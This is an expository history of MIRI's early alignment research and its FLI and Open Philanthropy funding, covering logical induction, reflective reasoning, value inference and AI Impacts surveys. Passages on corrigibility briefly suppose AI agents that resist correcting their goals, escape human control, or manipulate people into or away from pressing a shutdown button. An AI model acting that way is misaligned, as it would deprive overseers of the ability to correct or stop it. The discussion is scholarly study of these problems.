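MIRI argued that engineers need to know what an ideal solution would look like before they can trust an approximation. It did not expect anyone to build an AI out of logical proofs or fit it with the shutdown button described in the paper. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the argument with the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because a chess position does not determine the next move the way one step of a calculation determines the next. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but the idea explains what practical chess programs approximate.

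Soares and Fallenstein admitted that theory might still develop in the ordinary course of AI research, but they worried that it would come too late. Engineers could reach smarter-than-human AI with methods that work for reasons nobody quite understands, and such a system would probably not be aligned. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), the retitled version of the agenda, explains how MIRI chose its problems. They had to be concrete enough for immediate progress, neglected by other researchers, more useful for aligning AI than for making it powerful, and unsafe to leave to AI systems. An AI with almost any goal has reason to improve its own eyesight, for example, but one with the wrong goal may have no reason to correct that goal.

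Soares argued in the FLI post that early theory can be useful, citing quantum algorithms, which researchers studied long before anyone had a large quantum computer. The comparison is weaker than it looks because those researchers knew the physical laws that a quantum computer would use, whereas MIRI did not know how an advanced AI would work. The agenda's first version said that the research might prove irrelevant and called this a risk of any work done in advance. That is a reason to accept some risk of waste, but it does not show that these six problems were the best ones to choose.

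### Open Philanthropy's doubts and MIRI's reply

In 2016 the American funder Open Philanthropy published an assessment of this research. Daniel Dewey, who had helped draft FLI's priorities document and now worked for the funder, was one of the main investigators. He spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and its relevance to safer AI. Four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed recent MIRI papers.

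Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, tentatively, that MIRI's agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. Open Philanthropy's advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy compared the output it reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave $500,000. Its reasons for the grant included uncertainty about its own judgement and MIRI's early role in explaining the alignment problem.

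The verdict on progress covers only part of MIRI's agenda. Of the five results under review, four concerned logical uncertainty and one reflective reasoning, so the review did not assess MIRI's work on corrigibility or value learning. Open Philanthropy had also asked for a selection that favoured newer staff. The doubt about relevance was broader and more damaging.

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that practical systems would almost certainly not rest on logic. He also agreed that a reasoner using probabilities in a principled way would probably escape the Löbian problem, since people more or less trust their own reasoning. But he argued that a rule of thumb is unlikely to work well if it approximates an ideal that fails. When a reviewer suggested adding enough axioms for any finite number of successors, he replied that this treated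 a symptom, and that MIRI was studying self-trust in logic to find out what was missing from theories of reasoning in general.

Soares traced most of the disagreement to two judgements. He thought it would be very hard to align a smarter-than-human system without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and he thought basic research had a better chance of changing which kind of AI came first. The second judgement matters more to the case for MIRI's agenda, because Soares and his critics agreed that, by default, people would probably not understand the first smarter-than-human systems in this way. If theory could not change the path of AI development, the agenda would lose much of its practical value. Deep learning has since produced the leading AI systems without the theory MIRI wanted. This counts against the hope of changing course, but supports MIRI's warning that capability could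 arrive before understanding.

### What became of the problems

MIRI's clearest success was in logical uncertainty. Two of the papers the reviewers criticised had each solved part of the problem. One gave a method for respecting logical relations between claims, and the other a method for learning from patterns, such as the frequency of digits in pi. These simple methods were not compatible. MIRI (2016) reported that the attempt to combine them had led to "logical induction", and the full paper followed within weeks.

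Logical induction treats probabilities as market prices. Computer programs trade in claims such as "this digit of pi is 7", and a share pays out if the claim proves true. The algorithm sets prices so that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. If the prices of claims about distant digits kept differing from 1/10 in a predictable way, a program could profit from the error, so the prices move towards 1/10 long before anyone computes the digits. The method is far too slow for practical use, and its guarantees apply only in the long run. One reviewer of the earlier work had already objected to such guarantees, preferring to know whether a particular system behaves reasonably now.

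Open Philanthropy (2017) renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years but restated the doubts behind its smaller first grant. Yudkowsky himself judged in 2023 that most of MIRI's research lines had not succeeded.

In 2016, however, Yudkowsky had set a different standard for this work. He wrote, in an email that Soares published with his replies, that most of the benefit came from stating problems clearly enough for people to see that they were open. He considered Armstrong's original version of utility indifference a complete failure as a solution, but a large advance in clarity. Corrigibility has done well by that measure, because philosophers have continued to work on the problem in the form that MIRI gave it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes to make shutdown the agent's goal, in effect deliberately choosing the bottom row of the table. An agent that learned how to escape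 human control would then switch itself off. The paper responds to the 2015 objection that such an agent would manipulate people into pressing the button, and argues that the danger is not so serious. But to get useful work out of the agent, people would presumably have to keep the button out of its reach until the work was done, and during that time it would have a motive to manipulate them.

Work on self-trust has also continued. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and offers two replacements that avoid Löb's obstacle. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), Amin proposed that a self-modifying system should attach a proof to each change, for a small trusted program to check. She argues that advances in verification and large language models make the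 idea worth revisiting. If the checker never changes, the system does not have to prove that its successor's reasoning is sound, but the guarantee then depends entirely on the checker and on the properties people ask it to check.

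## MIRI projects in FLI's 2015 grant round

In January 2015, soon after the San Juan conference, Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. According to FLI's announcement of the winners, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Musk donated after seeing how many leading AI researchers had signed the open letter. MIRI won two grants totaling $299,310 and took part in two others that went to researchers at Oxford and Cambridge.

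### The call for proposals and the selection

FLI issued its call for proposals the same month and attached the priorities document. The call, on FLI's website under *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, offered about $6 million of Musk's money to researchers at universities and other nonprofits. Projects could get roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for up to three years, and a research centre on AI policy could get up to $2 million. For computer science, the call used the priorities document's four headings.

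Two of the criteria suited MIRI. FLI gave priority to work that would keep AI beneficial even if it came to "greatly supersede current capabilities". It also wanted to fund speculative or unfashionable research that government agencies and companies probably would not.

Applicants had until March 1 to send a short summary, a rough budget and a CV. A panel chosen by FLI screened these and invited the most promising applicants to submit full proposals by May 17. Outside experts then reviewed the proposals in confidence, and a panel met in late June to decide who would get how much. According to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), 300 researchers asked for $105 million in total, and there were 16 reviewers. On July 1 FLI announced 37 winners, about one applicant in eight.

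Daniel Dewey, one of the drafters of the priorities document, helped FLI run the competition. Open Philanthropy's programme officer Howie Lempel read first-round applications with Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei joined the review panel and argued for eleven proposals to go through to the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy decided that $6 million would leave good projects unfunded, and in May it told FLI to expect at least $1 million more. At the June meeting it settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal that the panel considered among the strongest.

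Some of these people had ties to MIRI. The charity evaluator GiveWell, which had helped create Open Philanthropy, disclosed these ties in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's former director, was by then a GiveWell analyst, and Nate Soares shared a house with two others. There is no evidence that these ties helped MIRI's applications.

### Why the totals differ

FLI has given several totals for the round. Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, put it at about $7 million, FLI's annual report put it at $7.1 million, and the website now gives $6.5 million. The two higher figures are close to the $7,186,000 available from Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's contribution, but the 37 amounts in the annual report add up to $6,704,830.

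Musk's conditions may explain part of the gap. FLI had to spend his money in three equal yearly installments, which made it hard to use all of it because some projects lasted only one or two years. FLI also paid the longer grants one year at a time, so some teams may have received less than the panel recommended. The $6.5 million could be the total FLI eventually paid, but FLI does not say so.

### MIRI's share

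| Project | Lead | Amount | Period | MIRI's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests | Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | $250,000 | Three years | Recipient |
| AI Impacts | Katja Grace, MIRI | $49,310 | September 2015 to September 2016 | Recipient |
| Inferring Human Values | Owain Evans, Oxford | $227,212 | 2015 to 2018 | Jessica Taylor to collaborate |
| Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning | Ramana Kumar, Cambridge | $36,750 | Probably one year | Fallenstein to collaborate; MIRI administered the money |

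MIRI's own two grants made up 4.5% of the $6.7 million. Using either of FLI's other totals changes this by a few tenths of a percentage point. All four projects together made up 8.4%, but most of the difference is Evans's grant, which was not MIRI's money.

Nick Bostrom's $1.5 million grant was five times what MIRI won and more than a fifth of the round, but it was the only centre grant and paid for a joint Oxford-Cambridge institute on AI policy. The other 31 project grants are a fairer comparison. Fallenstein's tied for fourth largest, behind those of Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi and the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang, and the average project grant was about $149,000. The panel was fairly generous to MIRI's technical work, given how small and unconventional the institute was.

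In its review of 2015, MIRI (2016) reported receiving $166,943 from FLI that year and expecting about $80,000 in each of the next two. The 2015 amount is close to a third of Fallenstein's grant plus all of Grace's and Kumar's, which suggests that Kumar's project had funding for one year. FLI's payments were about a tenth of the $1.58 million in contributions MIRI received in 2015.

### Results of the technical agenda grant

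Fallenstein's project had the same title as the overview of MIRI's agenda. Its abstract opened with FLI's priorities document, which had cited that overview. MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* says the money would pay for workshops and "a few person-years of research". The proposal mainly aimed to develop better models of corrigible agents, a theory of agents that are part of their own environment, and ways for agents to cooperate.

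Revathi Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Benja Fallenstein*, an FLI article, lists six papers under the grant. (This is a different Kumar from the one at Cambridge.) The article calls logical induction the largest result. Three of the other papers made progress on different problems:

- **Cooperation:** Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited computing power. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that the other will. They can then prove that if their cooperation is provable, they will cooperate, and by the theorem they do. Earlier proofs of this kind had assumed unlimited computing power.
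- **Prediction among equals:** Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein worked on the "grain of truth" problem. A player who learns by weighing up possible opponents needs the real opponent to be among them, but that opponent may be just as complex and may be modelling the player in turn. The paper describes idealised agents that can do this and shows that they come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone.
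- **Limited optimisation:** Taylor's "quantilizer" chooses at random from, say, the best tenth of the actions a person might take, rather than searching for the single best one. No action then becomes more than ten times as likely as it was for the person, which limits the danger from a badly specified goal.

It's hard to say how much of this the grant paid for. The grant was worth about $83,000 a year, roughly a twentieth of MIRI's 2015 income from contributions. The grain of truth paper relied on research that began before 2015. FLI lists the papers it counts as results of the project, but MIRI might have produced many of them without the grant.

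MIRI made the least progress on the first aim, corrigibility. In its 2015 review, it reported "only limited progress" on making AI tolerate errors and wondered whether corrigibility was harder than it had thought. The priorities document had given a more hopeful assessment of the problem.

FLI also lists MIRI's 2016 events among the workshops its programme funded. The largest was a 22-day series of talks and workshops in Berkeley, which MIRI ran with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. More than 50 people from 25 institutions attended, including Russell, Rossi, Bart Selman and Thomas Dietterich, who had all won FLI grants.

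### Results of the other three projects

Ramana Kumar's project concerned the obstacle that Löb's theorem creates for an AI judging its successor. Researchers had theoretical ways around it, and Kumar and Fallenstein wanted to implement them in HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in higher-order logic. They presented their best-known result, *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, in August 2015. The paper shows how to specify an endless chain of reasoning systems in which each trusts the next, as long as none can keep putting off a task by passing it to the next.

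That paper did not come out of the grant, however. MIRI was already listing the technique among its recent results in July 2015, before most FLI projects were due to start in September. A year later, MIRI said it had learned a lot about practical snags from the continuing work but had made no major theoretical breakthrough. In *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, their slides for a 2017 conference, Kumar and Fallenstein called proofs about AI systems in general "premature", because nobody yet knew exactly what to prove. Future of Life Institute (2019) quotes Kumar as saying that the team built much of the infrastructure and learned what a prototype agent would require, which suggests that they had not built the agent itself.

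The Oxford project has clearer results. Existing methods for inferring what people want from what they do assumed that people plan perfectly. Evans and his colleagues wanted to allow for false beliefs and inconsistency. Suppose someone values a reward at its size divided by one plus the delay in days. Six days before it arrives, a reward of 10 is worth 10/7, or about 1.4, and a reward of 6 that arrives a day earlier is worth 6/6, or 1, so the person plans to wait for the larger one. But once the smaller reward is available, it is worth 6 and the larger one is worth 10/2, or 5, so the person takes the smaller one. An algorithm that assumes perfect planning could wrongly conclude that this person preferred the smaller reward all along.

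Revathi Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, describes two papers from the project. In the first, the team wrote an algorithm that allows for biases and false beliefs when explaining behaviour. It accurately recovered the preferences of simulated agents. The team also asked hundreds of people online to explain similar behaviour. The respondents often mentioned false beliefs or inconsistency without prompting, and their conclusions about preferences were much like the algorithm's. The second paper added short-sighted planners and procrastinators, and showed that a method assuming perfect planning can be wrong by any amount. Evans also led the writing of a free online textbook on these models.

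MIRI's part in this work is unclear. It had announced the project as a collaboration with Taylor, but FLI's article names six other people who worked with Evans and does not mention her. Evans's CV (2020) lists Andreas Stuhlmüller as the partner on the grant.

### AI Impacts and its surveys

AI Impacts, Grace's project on when advanced AI might arrive and what might follow, was the cheapest of MIRI's own projects. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that the FLI money and $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016.

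In one line of research, Katja Grace studied how often a technology makes decades of progress at once. Nuclear weapons were the most extreme case, according to Revathi Kumar's *AI Researcher Katja Grace* (2016). Explosive power per unit of weight had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, and then doubled more than eleven times with the first atomic bombs. At one doubling every 550 years, that is about 6,000 years of progress. Most technologies Grace studied had no such jump, or one worth 10 to 30 years, so she concluded that nobody should expect a big jump by default.

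AI Impacts became best known for surveying AI researchers. For its first survey, it contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. Together they gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at almost everything by 2060. For the automation of every occupation, the corresponding date was about 75 years later. The two questions are so similar that the gap casts doubt on both dates. The results appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) counts the survey as one of only four of its kind since 2006 to be published in an academic outlet.

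A survey in late 2023 drew 2,778 responses and brought the first date forward to 2047. The Future of Life Institute's *Katja Grace on the Largest Survey of AI Researchers* (2024) called it the largest yet. FLI does not attribute either survey to its grant. The first survey took place during the grant period, so the money may have helped indirectly by paying for staff. Open Philanthropy later gave AI Impacts $345,000, seven times the FLI grant, specifically for its expert survey.

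### MIRI's expansion in 2015

The San Juan conference changed MIRI's plans before any grant money arrived. Shortly afterwards, in January, MIRI's leaders concluded that funding for their field was about to improve and began preparing to grow. They arranged six summer workshops to introduce researchers to open problems in alignment. They also set up a three-week fellows programme for mathematicians and computer scientists with the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. By mid-July, two weeks after FLI named its winners, four of the workshops had finished and the fellows programme was under way.

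MIRI hired four research fellows that year: Patrick LaVictoire in March, Taylor in August, Critch in September and Scott Garrabrant in December. Soares moved from research to running the institute, so the core research team grew by only three, from three to six. MIRI also started paying its research associates, who were based elsewhere.

MIRI had planned to expand after seeing interest rise in 2014, and it credited both Bostrom's book and the San Juan conference with letting it move faster. Its supporters also supplied more of the money than FLI did, giving $632,011 in the 2015 summer fundraiser, nearly four times what FLI paid MIRI that year.

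The expansion may have mattered more to MIRI's research than the grants did. MIRI says it offered Garrabrant a job as a direct result of the summer events. He then led the work on logical induction.

### Open Philanthropy's assessment of the round

Open Philanthropy was pleased with the round overall. It praised the quality of the applications and thought the panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor people already working on AI safety. It found four research directions especially promising, though with low confidence:

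- making an AI's reasoning open to inspection
- keeping systems reliable in unfamiliar situations
- getting them to judge their own uncertainty correctly
- forecasting the development of AI

It also saw value in early attempts to teach AI what people want, and named the projects of Russell, Evans and Paul Christiano. AI Impacts fits the forecasting category, but none of these directions clearly covers Fallenstein's project. Open Philanthropy published its doubts about MIRI's agenda a year later.

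Most of Open Philanthropy's criticism concerned how FLI had run the competition. FLI received fewer very strong first-round proposals than its estimate had implied. The schedule was tight, and some applicants did not know what kinds of research were eligible. FLI also told finalists that requests below $100,000 had a better chance. Open Philanthropy thought this pressure on budgets might have driven away strong teams from leading institutions and might partly explain why there was so little work on deep learning.

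A year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy reported that grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or attended 87 workshops. It estimated that about eight projects had depended on its contribution, and judged that six of them were going fairly well. It had also become more worried that researchers might apply the AI safety label to work they would have done anyway.

Open Philanthropy thought that four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and that nine more were promising enough for it to consider funding them itself. It counted another eight grants to people or organisations in the effective altruism movement, and thought these recipients would have been somewhat likely to do similar work without FLI's money. It did not name the eight, but MIRI's technical project would fit the description, because MIRI had published its agenda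 before FLI announced the competition.
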